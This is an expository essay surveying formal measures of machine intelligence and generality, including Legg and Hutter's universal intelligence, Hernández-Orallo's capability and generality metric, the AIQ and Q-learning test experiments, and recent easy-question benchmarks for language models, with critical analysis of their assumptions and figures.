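Environments keep their weights of $2^{-K}$, so simple tasks matter as much as before. Alexander and Pedersen prove that the new score differs from the old one by less than any positive real number, so it can break ties but can't reorder agents whose old scores differed. They restrict the score to environments where the expected running total stays between −1 and 1. Discounting would also remove the paradox, but they accept Legg and Hutter's reasons for not discounting.

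### Weak constraints instead of short descriptions

In *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024), Michael Timothy Bennett rejects the link between simplicity and generalisation, arguing that simplicity belongs to the form of a description, whereas generalisation depends on what the described rule does. If a vocabulary has a word for every possible fact, any rule can be expressed in one word, so all rules are equally simple. Differences in complexity appear only when the vocabulary is limited. Bennett suggests that short descriptions tend to generalise in practice because engineers and natural selection favour vocabularies in which versatile rules are short. He argues for this explanation but doesn't test it.

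In *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, Bennett (2023) proposes weakness as an alternative to simplicity. A rule is weak if it rules out little, meaning that many complete statements are compatible with it. The rule "all things are blue crabs", for example, is short but far from weak. Bennett also constructs a case in which two rules fit the same examples, but the shorter contains one fact and is compatible with two of six possible statements, while the longer contains two facts and is compatible with four. He proves that if all tasks in a finite vocabulary are equally likely, choosing the weakest rule that fits the examples gives the best chance of generalising.

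Bennett tested this on binary addition and multiplication. Each complete task had 16 eight-bit strings, each with four input bits and four output bits. A program received some of the strings and picked either the weakest or the shortest rule that fitted them. It succeeded only if the rule reproduced all 16.

| Task | Strings seen | Success with weakest rule | Success with shortest rule |
|---|---|---|---|
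| Addition | 6 | 11% | 10% |
| Addition | 10 | 27% | 13% |
| Addition | 14 | 68% | 24% |
| Multiplication | 6 | 5% | 1% |
| Multiplication | 10 | 16% | 8% |
| Multiplication | 14 | 46% | 21% |

The weakest rule succeeded between 1.1 and 5 times as often. The 2024 paper calls this a "110 − 500% improvement", but those percentages are ratios, so the improvement was between 10 and 400 percent. The largest ratio compares 5 percent with 1 percent, and the smallest difference is well within the margin of error. The results with 14 strings are much clearer. All the results come from two tiny arithmetic problems in one logical vocabulary.

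The proof also depends on what counts as success. A rule gets credit for every further set of decisions it allows, so allowing more can only help. *Why the Third Axis Is Freedom* (Bennett, 2026), which calls weakness "freedom", makes this explicit for models that generate outputs. Suppose a new situation has three possible outputs, and the task is equally likely to require any non-empty combination of them. A model that permits one output meets the requirement with probability 1/7, one that permits two with probability 3/7, and one that permits all three always meets it. Bennett notes that this criterion doesn't penalise extra outputs. A rule that allows every action gives no guidance to an agent that has to choose one.

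Weakness also depends on the choice of language. It is a count of statements in a particular vocabulary, so a different vocabulary can change which rule is weakest, just as a different machine can change which program is shortest. Weighting all tasks equally is also a strong assumption, much like the one that Lattimore and Hutter called absurd.

The 2026 paper reports new experiments with neural networks. From the same pool of trained models, Bennett selected one by its validation score and another by its freedom, measured on unlabelled data from the broader task. When conditions changed, the freer model did better in 29 of 30 cases. This supports using freedom to choose between trained models, but the experiments did not compare freedom with description length.

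## Generality as solving the easy tasks first

Legg and Hutter's score is a single number, so it doesn't show whether an agent earned it with many modest skills or a few impressive ones. In *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) separate capability from generality, which the score combines. Capability is how much an agent can do along a scale of difficulty, and generality is how its successes are distributed along that scale. They call an agent fully general only if it covers all tasks up to some level of difficulty. That level can be low, so an assistant that does every very simple task and nothing else is fully general. A chess champion that can't find the right one of two buttons isn't fully general, because it fails a task easier than ones it can do.

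*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) explains why low variation in an agent's scores across tasks does not work as a measure of generality. An agent that does terribly at everything would count as perfectly general. An agent with scores of 6, 6, 4 and 6 would count as less general than one with 3, 3, 2 and 3, although it scores twice as high on every task. And if every task is pass or fail, the variance depends only on the share of passes, so it adds no information beyond that share.

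Variance also ignores difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks, with variances of 0.016 and 0.203. The agent with the higher variance is closer to full generality, because it is reliable on easy questions and fails mostly on hard ones. The lower-variance agent looks more general only when difficulty is ignored. It is about as unreliable on easy questions as on hard ones, and it gets every question in one of four subject areas wrong.

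### Difficulty and the search for a solution

Solving the easy tasks first requires a measure of difficulty. In his 2014 note, Hernández-Orallo sets a pass mark for each task and defines the task's difficulty as the length of the shortest policy that reaches it. This is a property of the solution, so it distinguishes easy tasks from simple ones. Among indifferent environments, those that every policy passes have the lowest difficulty, and those that no policy passes have infinite difficulty.

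But if difficulty is just the length of the shortest program that passes a task, a 500-bit learner can't pass any task with a difficulty above 500, however many tasks it can learn. Any task it passes has a difficulty of at most 500, because the learner is itself a 500-bit program that passes it.

Length alone also ignores running time, which Levin's Kt takes into account by adding its logarithm. The reason for the logarithm becomes clear if we imagine looking for a solution with no idea of what it is. The search goes in rounds. In round $h$, we run every program of length $l$ for $2^{h-l}$ steps, so a program one bit shorter gets twice as long. Programs mark their own ends, so the numbers $2^{-l}$ add up to at most 1, and the whole round takes at most $2^h$ steps. A solution of $l$ bits that needs $t$ steps finishes in the first round where

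$$2^{h-l} \ge t, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad h \ge l + \log_2 t.$$

The right-hand side is the solution's length plus the logarithm of its running time. The rounds up to that point take fewer than $2^{h+1}$ steps in total. One more bit of Kt therefore doubles this bound, whether it comes from a longer program or a slower one.

Levin states in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories* (2026), a new edition of a 1984 paper, that searching in order of increasing Kt is the fastest way to solve any search problem, within a constant factor. The constant can be enormous, because the search spends only about one step in $2^{100}$ on a clever 100-bit method.

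The search also has to verify any solution it finds. In a task that involves chance, a single success may be luck, so verification takes time too, and Hernández-Orallo left open in 2014 how to count that time. He also notes that with Kt there may be no difficulty above which an agent always fails, because a very short policy can pass a very difficult task if it runs for long enough. Testers therefore have to limit either the number of steps or the range of difficulties.

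### Three ways to draw a task

Legg and Hutter in effect draw tasks by their own descriptions, with probability $2^{-K}$, which doesn't control how difficult the tasks are.

One can instead draw a difficulty first, for example any level from 1 to 20 with equal probability, and then a task at that level. Easy and hard levels then count equally. But infinitely many tasks can share a level, so tasks within a level still need to be weighted by something like $2^{-K}$, and nearly all the tasks at one level may have the same solution.

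A third method draws a difficulty, then a solution of that length with equal probability, and then a task that this solution passes. Suppose there are 32 solutions of 5 bits, each for a different task, and one task has a description 10 bits shorter than the others. At this level, that task comes up about 97 percent of the time if we draw by difficulty alone, but only once in 32 draws on average if we draw by solution.

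The third method must also require that the task have no shorter solution, a condition that Hernández-Orallo's formula leaves out. Otherwise a task that every policy passes could come up at every level. In 2014 he thought drawing by difficulty was the more natural choice. *Is Spearman’s Law of Diminishing Returns (SLODR) Meaningful for Artificial Agents?*, written two years later, describes drawing by solution as a change from a diversity of tasks to a diversity of solutions. In *I.G* (2018), a long report on the same ideas, Hernández-Orallo prefers drawing by solution for that reason.

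Drawing by solution still favours simple skills. Every level counts the same, but the number of possible solutions roughly doubles with each bit, so learning one more solution of $h$ bits adds only about $2^{-h}$ of a level to an agent's total. A 4-bit solution adds a sixteenth of a level. If playing chess took a 40-bit solution, which is again far too low, it would add about a trillionth, as little as chess added in the toy world. The specialist still gets almost nothing for its one great skill, this time because it can't do so many other things of the same difficulty.

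### Capability, spread and generality

For each difficulty $h$, let $\psi(h)$ be the share of tasks at that difficulty that the agent solves. If we plot this against $h$, we get the agent's success curve. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues define capability, $\Psi$, as the area under the curve:

$$\Psi = \int_0^\infty \psi(h)\,dh.$$

An agent that solves everything up to 5 and nothing beyond has a capability of 5. So does an agent that solves half of everything up to 10. To tell them apart, one needs to know where the successes are, so the next quantity weights each success by its difficulty:

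$$M = \int_0^\infty h\,\psi(h)\,dh.$$

This is called the first moment, and one can think of it as the total effort behind the agent's successes. For a given capability, $M$ is smallest when the agent solves everything up to $\Psi$ and nothing above it, because replacing any of those successes with a harder one would raise $M$. In that case $M = \Psi^2/2$. The spread measures how far the agent is from this minimum, and generality is its reciprocal:

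$$S = \sqrt{2M - \Psi^2}, \qquad \text{generality} = \frac{1}{S}.$$

The square root puts the spread in the same units as difficulty. If an agent's limit varies from task to task following a bell curve that lies well above zero, $S$ equals the standard deviation of that curve.

Here are three agents with the same capability, tested on difficulties from 0 to 10:

| The agent solves | $\Psi$ | $M$ | $S$ | $1/S$ | Normalised generality |
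|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 5 | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite | +1 |
| Half the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Only the tasks above 5 | 5 | 37.5 | 7.07 | 0.14 | −1 |

The last column makes tests with different scales comparable. If $q$ is the highest difficulty in the test, the ratio $S^2 / [\Psi(q-\Psi)]$ is 0, 1 and 2 for the three agents, and subtracting it from 1 gives +1, 0 and −1. The final score is the square root of the absolute value of this result, with its original sign, which changes only the values in between. An agent whose success falls in a straight line from 100 percent on the easiest tasks to zero on the hardest gets 0.82.

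An agent that succeeds equally often at every difficulty level by guessing gets a generality score of 0. This is a change from 2016, when Hernández-Orallo described a random agent as "completely general, but not intelligent".

A fully general agent is predictable, because if it solves one task, it also solves every easier one. If two agents are fully general, the more capable one can do everything the other can. Neither is true of the agent that solves half the tasks at every level of difficulty, since another agent with the same curve might solve the other half.

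The exact formula matters. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, recommend evaluating language models by generality instead of intelligence, and they present their measure as following this one. They rightly object that an average score can't distinguish a system that fails only on trivial tasks from one that fails only on the hardest. But they define the squared spread as a variance around the agent's average solved difficulty:

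$$\int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh.$$

The measure gives about 10.4 both to the agent that solves every task up to difficulty 5 and to the one that solves only the tasks above 5, so it fails to distinguish them in the paper's own example. An agent that solves all the tasks from 0 to 10, twice as many, gets 83.3, so the measure ranks this perfect agent as less general than either.

### Storing solutions or searching for them

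Hernández-Orallo argues in the 2018 report that people would build agents that do the easy tasks first, or such agents would evolve, because this is the way to reach a given capability with the least effort. Suppose an agent already solves everything up to difficulty 10 and has 10.5 units of effort to spend, where each success takes effort equal to the task's difficulty. It can solve everything from 10 to 11, which adds 1 to its capability, or it can specialise in a tenth of the tasks at every level from 10 to 17.6, which takes the same effort but adds only 0.76.

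The calculation assumes all these tasks are equally likely to come up. If the specialist's tasks come up 1.32 times as often as the others, the two investments are equally good, and above that ratio, specialising is better. That ratio is not large, and most animals meet some tasks far more often than others. Hernández-Orallo accepts that evolution may produce specific skills for tasks that stay the same over many generations, such as navigating and eating. General ability is worthwhile when an animal can't predict what it will face, as may happen in foraging or hunting.

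An agent can cover all the easy tasks by storing a solution for each or by finding solutions when it needs them. The 2018 report works out the storage. There are $2^h$ possible solutions of $h$ bits, and each takes $h$ bits to store, so a table with every solution up to difficulty $\psi$ (here a single number) needs

$$\sum_{h=0}^{\psi} h\,2^h = (\psi-1)\,2^{\psi+1} + 2 \ \text{bits}.$$

For $\psi = 10$, the sum is 18,434 bits for 2,047 solutions, or only about two kilobytes. For $\psi = 30$, it is about 62 billion bits, or nearly eight gigabytes, and for $\psi = 100$, about $10^{32}$ bits. The table also needs a way to work out which solution the current task calls for. But the sum assumes that the solutions have nothing in common, and many could share parts.

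A learner that uses Levin's search only has to store the search program, but it spends time instead. Hernández-Orallo puts the expected number of steps at $2^{\psi/2}$, if difficulty means Kt and all levels up to $\psi$ are equally likely. For $\psi = 10$ that is 32 steps. This figure is too low, because it averages the difficulties first and only then converts the result into steps. Averaging the steps themselves over levels 0 to 10 gives

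$$\frac{2^0 + 2^1 + \cdots + 2^{10}}{11} = \frac{2{,}047}{11} \approx 186,$$

since the hardest tasks take most of the time. For $\psi = 30$ the gap is much wider, with 33,000 steps by his figure and 69 million by this one. So the learner saves nearly all the storage, but its search time also grows exponentially. The estimate also ignores the examples or feedback that a learner needs in order to know what the task is.

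The table and the learner solve the same tasks, so they have the same capability and are both fully general. An agent can therefore be general in this sense without learning. Hernández-Orallo warns against assuming that inherited abilities must be specialised, since an animal could in principle be born with a solution to every easy task. A big enough bundle of specialised routines would also count as a generalist. But the bundle would more than double in size with every extra bit of difficulty, which is a practical reason to expect general agents to learn.

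### Mazes and letter series

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to a maze test, in which a person traces a route through a lattice to collect as many yellow dots as possible. An attempt succeeds if no other route would collect more. They gave 23 mazes to 496 people. The difficulties ranged from 8.88 to 19.41, on a scale based on features such as maze size, dot density and the number of steps.

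The mean normalised generality was 0.31, and 66 people (13.31 percent) scored below zero, meaning they did worse on easier mazes. The mean is lower than it may sound, since an agent whose success fell in a straight line from 57 percent on the easiest mazes to 43 percent on the hardest would get the same score. The paper suggests that the negative scores may come from strategies that suit only some mazes, such as always grabbing the nearest dots or staying near the middle. Luck may also account for some of them, since each person gave only 23 answers.

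The letter-series test is closer to the theory because its difficulties come from Kt. A person sees a sequence of letters and has to continue it or fill a gap. The series a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a difficulty of 9. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has a difficulty of 12. It alternates between a sequence that goes backwards (a, z, y, x) and one that moves forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

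Among 48 people, the mean normalised generality was 0.45, equivalent to a straight-line fall from 65 to 35 percent. The difficulties came from a calculation about computer programs, not from data on which series people find hard, so even a moderate fit is some evidence that Kt captures part of what makes a puzzle difficult for humans. But the test had only 35 items according to the paper's text, or 25 according to one caption, and they were all of the same kind.

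The study also included 12 computer programs. Several of them gave the same letter every time, and one repeated the last letter it was given. Their capability and generality were mostly low. Two others looked for arithmetic progressions and reached capabilities between 11 and 12, but they were less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series that followed this pattern but missed simple ones that didn't. MagicHaskeller, which writes short programs to fit examples and wasn't designed for letter series, was close to the human average on both measures.

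These programs are now of historical interest, as are the six image-recognition networks that the paper compared with humans and macaques. The humans and monkeys were right more than 60 percent of the time on all the least distorted images, and none of the networks was. The results still illustrate that capability and generality can vary separately, but they don't measure how general current systems are.

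In both human studies, more capable people were no less general. The correlation between capability and generality was 0.03 for the mazes and 0.36 for the letter series. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues contrast this with a finding by Charles Spearman, the psychologist who introduced the general factor in test results. Spearman found that scores on different tests were less correlated among people of normal ability (mean correlation 0.47) than among people of low ability (0.78). The comparison is loose, because Spearman's correlations describe a group and the new measure of generality describes one person.

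A low generality score can also mean that the difficulty scale is wrong. In another of the paper's examples, ten rats had to tell a new smell from ones they had met before, out of as many as 72, and the number of smells to remember was the measure of difficulty. Most rats did almost equally well at every level, so the mean normalised generality was only 0.28. The rats' memories may have been erratic, or the number of smells may not be what makes this task hard for a rat, and the score can't distinguish between these explanations.

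### How much depends on the difficulty scale

Stretching or squeezing the scale without changing the order of the tasks leaves a fully general agent fully general, and the other two agents in the table at 0 and −1. But it can reverse a comparison of capabilities. Suppose one agent solves everything up to 6 bits of Kt, and another solves only the tasks from 5 to 10 bits. Measured in bits, the first is more capable, by 6 to 5. If we measure difficulty in search steps, with $2^h$ steps for $h$ bits, the second is more capable, by 992 to 63. Hernández-Orallo prefers scales with a natural unit that one can add up, but this doesn't settle the choice, because bits and steps both have one.

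A different measure of difficulty may also change the order of the tasks. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues took the answers of 419 programs that sort 150 iris flowers into three species and evaluated them under two measures of difficulty. When a flower's difficulty was the share of its ten most similar flowers that belonged to other species, the most capable program was a neural network and the most general was a kind of decision tree. When difficulty was the number of questions a decision tree needed to identify the flower, the most capable was a linear discriminant and the most general was a support vector machine.

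Changing the reference machine also changes the difficulty scale. Hernández-Orallo argues that shifting difficulties by a limited number of bits does less harm than multiplying the weights in Legg and Hutter's score. He adds that the shift matters most for agents with low capability. His argument works for the difficulty of a single task, but not for the share of tasks that an agent solves at each difficulty level.

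To see why, take an agent that solves half the tasks at every level, and suppose that each task has its own solution. Now switch to a language that adds ten more bits to the solutions the agent can't find than to the ones it can. The number of solutions doubles with each bit, so the unsolved tasks at any new level come from an old level ten bits below that of the solved tasks, and there are about a thousandth as many of them. The agent now solves at least 99.9 percent of the tasks at every level, so its capability nearly doubles and it looks almost perfectly general.

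The choice of tasks matters as much as the scale. Hernández-Orallo notes that if a test consists of one task with a range of pass marks, every agent's success curve is a single step, because an agent that reaches a high mark also reaches all the lower ones. A chess program would therefore count as fully general on a test made up only of chess at different pass marks. The measure shows whether an agent covers the easy tasks in a given set, but not whether that set is broad.

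Even with a broad set and a good scale, a fully general agent may be very weak. *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks* (2018) compares an agent that is perfect up to difficulty 5 with one that is perfect up to 2. Both have infinite generality, but the first is more capable, so describing an agent requires both its capability and its generality. An agent that solves nothing has $\Psi = 0$, $M = 0$ and hence $S = 0$, so its unnormalised generality is also infinite. Hernández-Orallo found the same problem with using the variance.

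## What tests on simple tasks have shown

The maze and letter-series studies each used one kind of task, and the researchers chose its difficulty. A test that followed Legg and Hutter's definition would instead draw tasks of every kind at random, each with probability $2^{-K}$. Two groups built tests along these lines around 2010. The agents they tested are now outdated, but the tests still show what happens when researchers draw tasks at random.

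### Drawing programs at random

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, by Shane Legg and Joel Veness, describes a test called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. No program can compute $K$, so the test draws programs at random, as Solomonoff did with coin flips. A computer generates random symbols until it produces the one that ends a program, and that program becomes an environment. Short programs come up more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without anyone calculating the weights. The agent's score is its average reward over the sample.

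The reference machine is BF, a tiny programming language with eight instructions, extended with a ninth that writes a random symbol. In each round, the program can read the agent's actions from an input tape and write a reward and an observation to an output tape. For example, the two-symbol program `,.` reads an action and writes it out as the reward, so the highest-numbered action always pays best. A random bit at the start of each program determines whether to flip the sign of the rewards. If the sign is flipped in this example, the lowest-numbered action pays best.

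Legg and Veness discarded any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single round, since it might never halt. About 90 percent of programs stayed within the limit. They also discarded programs with no instruction to read, which can't respond to the agent, and programs with no instruction to write, which can't reward it. Both are indifferent environments, so removing them doesn't affect the ranking. The time limit departs more seriously from the theory, because the Solomonoff prior gives large weights to short programs that run for a very long time. However, raising the limit had no measurable effect on the scores.

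The AIQ test also combines rewards differently from Legg and Hutter's measure, because nobody can check whether a random program keeps its total reward within their limit of 1. Each round gives a reward between −100 and +100, and the agent's result is its average reward over a fixed number of rounds. In a long run, early mistakes barely lower this average, which largely answers Hibbard's objection that the original measure judges agents before they have had time to learn.

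### How the agents ranked

After 100,000 rounds per environment, the agents ranked as follows, from lowest to highest:

1. The random agent scored zero, because the sign flips cancel out whatever it earns.
2. Freq keeps the average reward for each action, ignores observations, and usually picks the action with the best average.
3. Q(0) is a basic form of Q-learning, which estimates the future reward that follows each action in each situation. It can therefore give up a small reward now for a larger one later.
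4. Q(λ) also credits each reward to several earlier actions.
5. HLQ(λ) does the same and adjusts its own learning rate.
6. MC-AIXI is a rough approximation of AIXI. It learns to predict its environment from recent history and plans by simulating possible futures.

Legg and Veness expected this order. Legg and Hutter had ranked agents in theory, but nobody had added up the weights to show that more sophisticated learners score higher on average. The AIQ test estimates that average for one reference machine, using 10,000 random programs for every agent except MC-AIXI, which was too slow to run on that many.

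With fewer rounds per environment, MC-AIXI lost its lead, while the other agents stayed in the same order. Its model of the world takes longer to learn, just as the two-step learner's larger table takes longer to fill. More planning consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but a longer memory seemed to stop helping beyond a certain length.

None of the agents was a specialist, so the test didn't check whether a chess program ranks below a table learner. Skill at chess couldn't have added much to an agent's score anyway. If chess takes 40 bits, as in the toy world, the chance that 10,000 draws include it even once is about one in 100 million.

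The ranking stayed the same after several small changes to the machine, such as using 2, 10 or 20 symbols instead of 5, or swapping the order of rewards and observations. These are all variants of BF, so they don't show how the agents would rank under a very different language. But BF was the first and only machine that Legg and Veness tried, so they didn't search for one that gave the ranking they wanted. *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018) repeated the experiment. The scores of Freq and the three Q-learners matched the original results well, but MC-AIXI's did not, so its result is the least certain of the six.

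### People against a basic learning algorithm

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) proposed a test that people, animals and machines could all take. In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) built a simplified prototype of the test and used it on 20 people and a Q-learning agent.

Each environment in the prototype consists of three to nine cells with random connections between them. Two objects called Good and Evil move from cell to cell, each repeating the same fixed sequence of moves. The agent gains reward when it lands on Good and loses reward when it lands on Evil, but nobody tells it which is which. An agent that moves at random has an expected reward of zero, and no action can lock an agent into permanent reward or punishment.

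The human participants were PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department. They saw coloured squares and neutral symbols on a screen, while Q-learning received the same information as data. Everyone played seven environments, each a different size, with 20 moves in the smallest and 80 in the largest. Q-learning's average score was 0.259, and the humans' was 0.237.

The difference between people and Q-learning is not statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from a Q-learning lead of about 0.09 to a human lead of about 0.05. A large human advantage on this test is therefore unlikely, even though Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning very intelligent.

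Both averages were also low. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales* (Insa Cabrera, 2011), a master's thesis on the same prototype, several programs made 10,000 moves in one eight-cell environment. Q-learning reached about 0.625, and a program that could see Good's next move in advance reached about 0.83. The test with people was much too short for Q-learning to reach that score. In the nine-cell environment there are $9 \times 8 \times 9 = 648$ ways to place Good, Evil and the agent, since Good and Evil never share a cell. Q-learning treats each arrangement as a separate situation, and it had only 80 moves.

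Most of the people said afterwards that they hadn't understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through the test, and some found the colours of the cells distracting. Q-learning also had an advantage because the researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings on similar environments and kept the best. But people could carry what they learned from one exercise to the next.

Insa Cabrera assumes that people are more intelligent than Q-learning and concludes that the prototype fails as a universal test. Legg and Veness apply the same standard when they count the expected ranking as a success for AIQ. Both judge a test by whether it reproduces a ranking they already believed. This is a sensible way to find faults in a test, but it can't settle what intelligence is.

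The result doesn't contradict Legg and Hutter's definition either, since they never included people in their ranking of agents. Legg and Veness suspect that algorithms are better suited than people to environments with random patterns. The safest conclusion is that scores on this prototype don't help predict how people and Q-learning compare elsewhere, since people can do many tasks that Q-learning can't.

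### Why the same simple environments keep coming back

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues suspect that the prior is the cause of the problem. It favours very simple patterns and assigns almost no probability to environments with rich interaction, such as those where other agents respond to what you do.

Their own rule for choosing the number of cells, from two to nine, shows how strong this preference is. Each extra cell halves the probability, so about half of all environments would have two cells, about a quarter would have three, and only one in 255 would have nine. The AIQ test also favours short programs. If all ten BF symbols (the nine instructions and the end marker) are equally likely, the program `,.` comes up about once in 1,000 draws, while any particular program of 30 symbols comes up about once in $10^{31}$.

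Long programs do appear in the AIQ test because there are so many of them, and more than 60 percent of the test's programs had over ten symbols. But most long random programs don't pose interesting challenges. Some are simple tasks with idle code attached, such as `,.+`, which behaves exactly like `,.`. Others are jumbled, and many programs of 30 or more symbols seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness. A program for a partner who bargains or cooperates would need a great many instructions in the right order, which random typing will practically never produce. Insa Cabrera compares this to evolution, which took many millions of years to produce social behaviour.

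Drawing the same short programs repeatedly also wastes computing time. Legg and Veness partly avoided this by sampling more from groups of programs where an agent's results varied widely, then correcting the average for the uneven sampling. For HLQ(λ), this cut the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40 percent to 20 percent. The shortest programs kept their full weight in the score but took fewer runs to measure.

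The prior is nevertheless a poor explanation for the result with people. Everyone played each size from three to nine cells exactly once, so the prototype didn't draw the size at random, and it didn't draw programs from a universal machine either. Good and Evil followed random sequences of moves and would have ignored the agent however long those sequences were, so no choice of weights could have produced rich interaction in these environments. The experiment is therefore much better evidence against this set of environments than against the Solomonoff prior.

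Insa Cabrera suggests an adaptive test that moves quickly to environments at the agent's own level, and proposes placing previously tested agents in the environment with it. A first trial of shared environments ran Q-learning with three other programs for 10,000 moves, in 100 environments each of three, six and nine cells. The agents didn't have to share rewards, so the other programs didn't change how much reward Q-learning could get. Q-learning still did worse than before they were added, because it treated every new arrangement of the other agents as a new situation. Two programs that followed fixed rules for finding Good did as well as before.

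This is a practical test of the button task with an irrelevant picture. A learner that keeps a separate entry for each thing it sees may master the plain version of a task and still do badly in many versions with extra detail.

### Easy questions for current systems

Highly capable AI systems still make mistakes on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 language models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front are not steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The paper contrasts failures on such questions with AI's achievements in mathematics, including its work on the Navier–Stokes problem.

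The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The exam's main measure is stricter. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly on each of four attempts, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models averaged 85.8 percent by this measure. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4 percent. All five passed every family when one correct answer in four attempts was enough, which shows that they were able to answer the questions, but not reliably.

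The errors also cluster. If a model were right 97 percent of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right in only 61 percent of families. The pass rate is about 86 percent, so nearly all the mistakes fall in the remaining 14 percent of families, where roughly one answer in five is wrong.

Kelly and colleagues built each family of questions from one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers then kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. The questions are therefore not a fair sample of easy tasks, and current models presumably do better on easy questions chosen without these filters.

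The 96 to 98 percent figure is the one to compare with the universal intelligence score. An agent that is right 97 percent of the time in an environment gets 97 percent of that environment's weight. Legg and Hutter's measure gives no extra credit for being right every time, although a user who leaves a system to work unsupervised may care mostly about that.

A bigger obstacle to using the exam as evidence about simple tasks is that a task can be easy for people without having low $K$. A photograph of coffee mugs takes many bits to describe. A program that can find mugs and steam in any photograph is also long, so the task may not have a short solution either. People find it easy because they already have a visual system and years of practice.

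Errors of visual perception accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31 percent, and miscounted objects 23 percent. Since 316 of the 544 questions include an image, the models must have gone wrong on those about twice as often as on text, or more. Some text questions, such as those that involve manipulating symbols by a fixed rule, are probably much closer to low $K$, and extra reasoning time helped far more with text than with images. The exam therefore shows that machines and people can find different things easy, but not that current models fail the tasks to which the Solomonoff prior gives the most weight.

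A test based on program length would address that question more directly. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, proposes such a test for current models, based on compression and prediction at increasing levels of complexity.

### What a failure shows

Failing a very simple test can be much stronger evidence than passing it. François Chollet, who designed the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, made this point in January 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). He regards failure on ARC-AGI-1 as a sign of "a near-total inability to adapt or problem-solve in unfamiliar situations". A system that passes has some ability to deal with new problems and isn't relying purely on memorised skill, but it may still be far from human intelligence.

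Some made-up numbers show why failing a simple test is stronger evidence about whether a system is a general learner than passing one. Suppose 99 percent of general learners pass the test, and so do 50 percent of all other systems. If a system is initially as likely as not to be a general learner, a pass raises that probability from 50 to 66 percent, while a failure lowers it to 2 percent.

This depends on general learners almost never failing. If they failed a fifth of the time, a failure would lower the probability only to 29 percent. One wrong answer about coffee mugs is therefore weak evidence against a model that usually gets the question right. Failing every time would be much stronger evidence. Testers also have to rule out other causes of failure. The people who took the 2011 prototype did poorly at least partly because they hadn't yet worked out what the exercise was.

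The universal intelligence score doesn't contain this asymmetry. In the toy world, complete success in "up pays" adds 1/16 to an agent's score, and complete failure forfeits the same 1/16. Failure is more informative than success only when we use one result to predict others, and only if agents that can learn hard things can nearly always learn easy ones too. An agent with a single fault, like the learner that could never press button 7, breaks this pattern. A tester who chose only the task with button 7 would badly underestimate that agent, so testers have good reason to use many simple tasks instead of one.

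## Objections to treating generality as breadth of competence

Tests on many simple tasks show how widely an agent succeeds, but not how it does so. Some critics of Legg and Hutter's approach think that how a system succeeds is what makes it intelligent. Others accept that generality is a matter of breadth but doubt that anyone can measure breadth without choosing tasks arbitrarily. Either objection might show that a generally intelligent agent can fail at simple tasks, or it might support only the much weaker conclusion that success at simple tasks isn't enough.

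### A table that answers everything

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a sensible conversation for an hour by looking up every reply. Its programmers have written down all sensible conversations of that length. When a person types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with everything said so far, and types the next line. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on how good the behaviour is.

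A table like this can replace any learner for a limited time. Take a learner that presses "up" first, stays with a button that pays, and switches when it doesn't. If it only ever observes whether it got a reward, its next action depends on nothing but its past rewards. Before round $k$ there are $2^{k-1}$ possible reward histories, so a table that covers 100 rounds needs

$$2^0 + 2^1 + \cdots + 2^{99} = 2^{100} - 1 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{30}$$

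entries. The learner itself fits into a few lines of code. For 100 rounds, the two agents choose the same actions and earn the same rewards.

Legg and Hutter's definition treats them as equally intelligent up to that point, because it depends only on performance. This is practical, because if internal workings counted, we would have to know which ones mattered before we could assess an octopus or an unfamiliar machine. But anyone who finds it obvious that Block's machine isn't intelligent will see this equal treatment as a reason to reject the definition.

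Unlike the learner, the table has no answers after round 100, and each extra round would double its size. If a task spreads its payments evenly over 1,000 rounds, the table covers only the first tenth of them. An added instruction to "repeat your last action" in later rounds would be a rule rather than a stored answer. The table also contains far less information than its size suggests. A short program can print all of it by running the learner on every possible history, so the table's Kolmogorov complexity is only slightly higher than the learner's. Chollet says the only intelligence at work in a program with hand-written answers is the engineer's, and one could likewise say that the only intelligence at work in Block's table is that of whoever filled it in.

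None of this refutes Block's argument, which only requires that the machine be possible in principle. His example counts against treating broad success as sufficient for intelligence. It doesn't show that an agent can fail at simple tasks and still be intelligent, because Block's machine never fails within its range.

*Disentangling competence and intelligence*, a forum post, argues that Legg and Hutter's phrase about achieving goals in a wide range of environments describes general competence better than general intelligence. An agent that loses its legs, for example, can achieve fewer goals in many environments even though its thinking hasn't changed.

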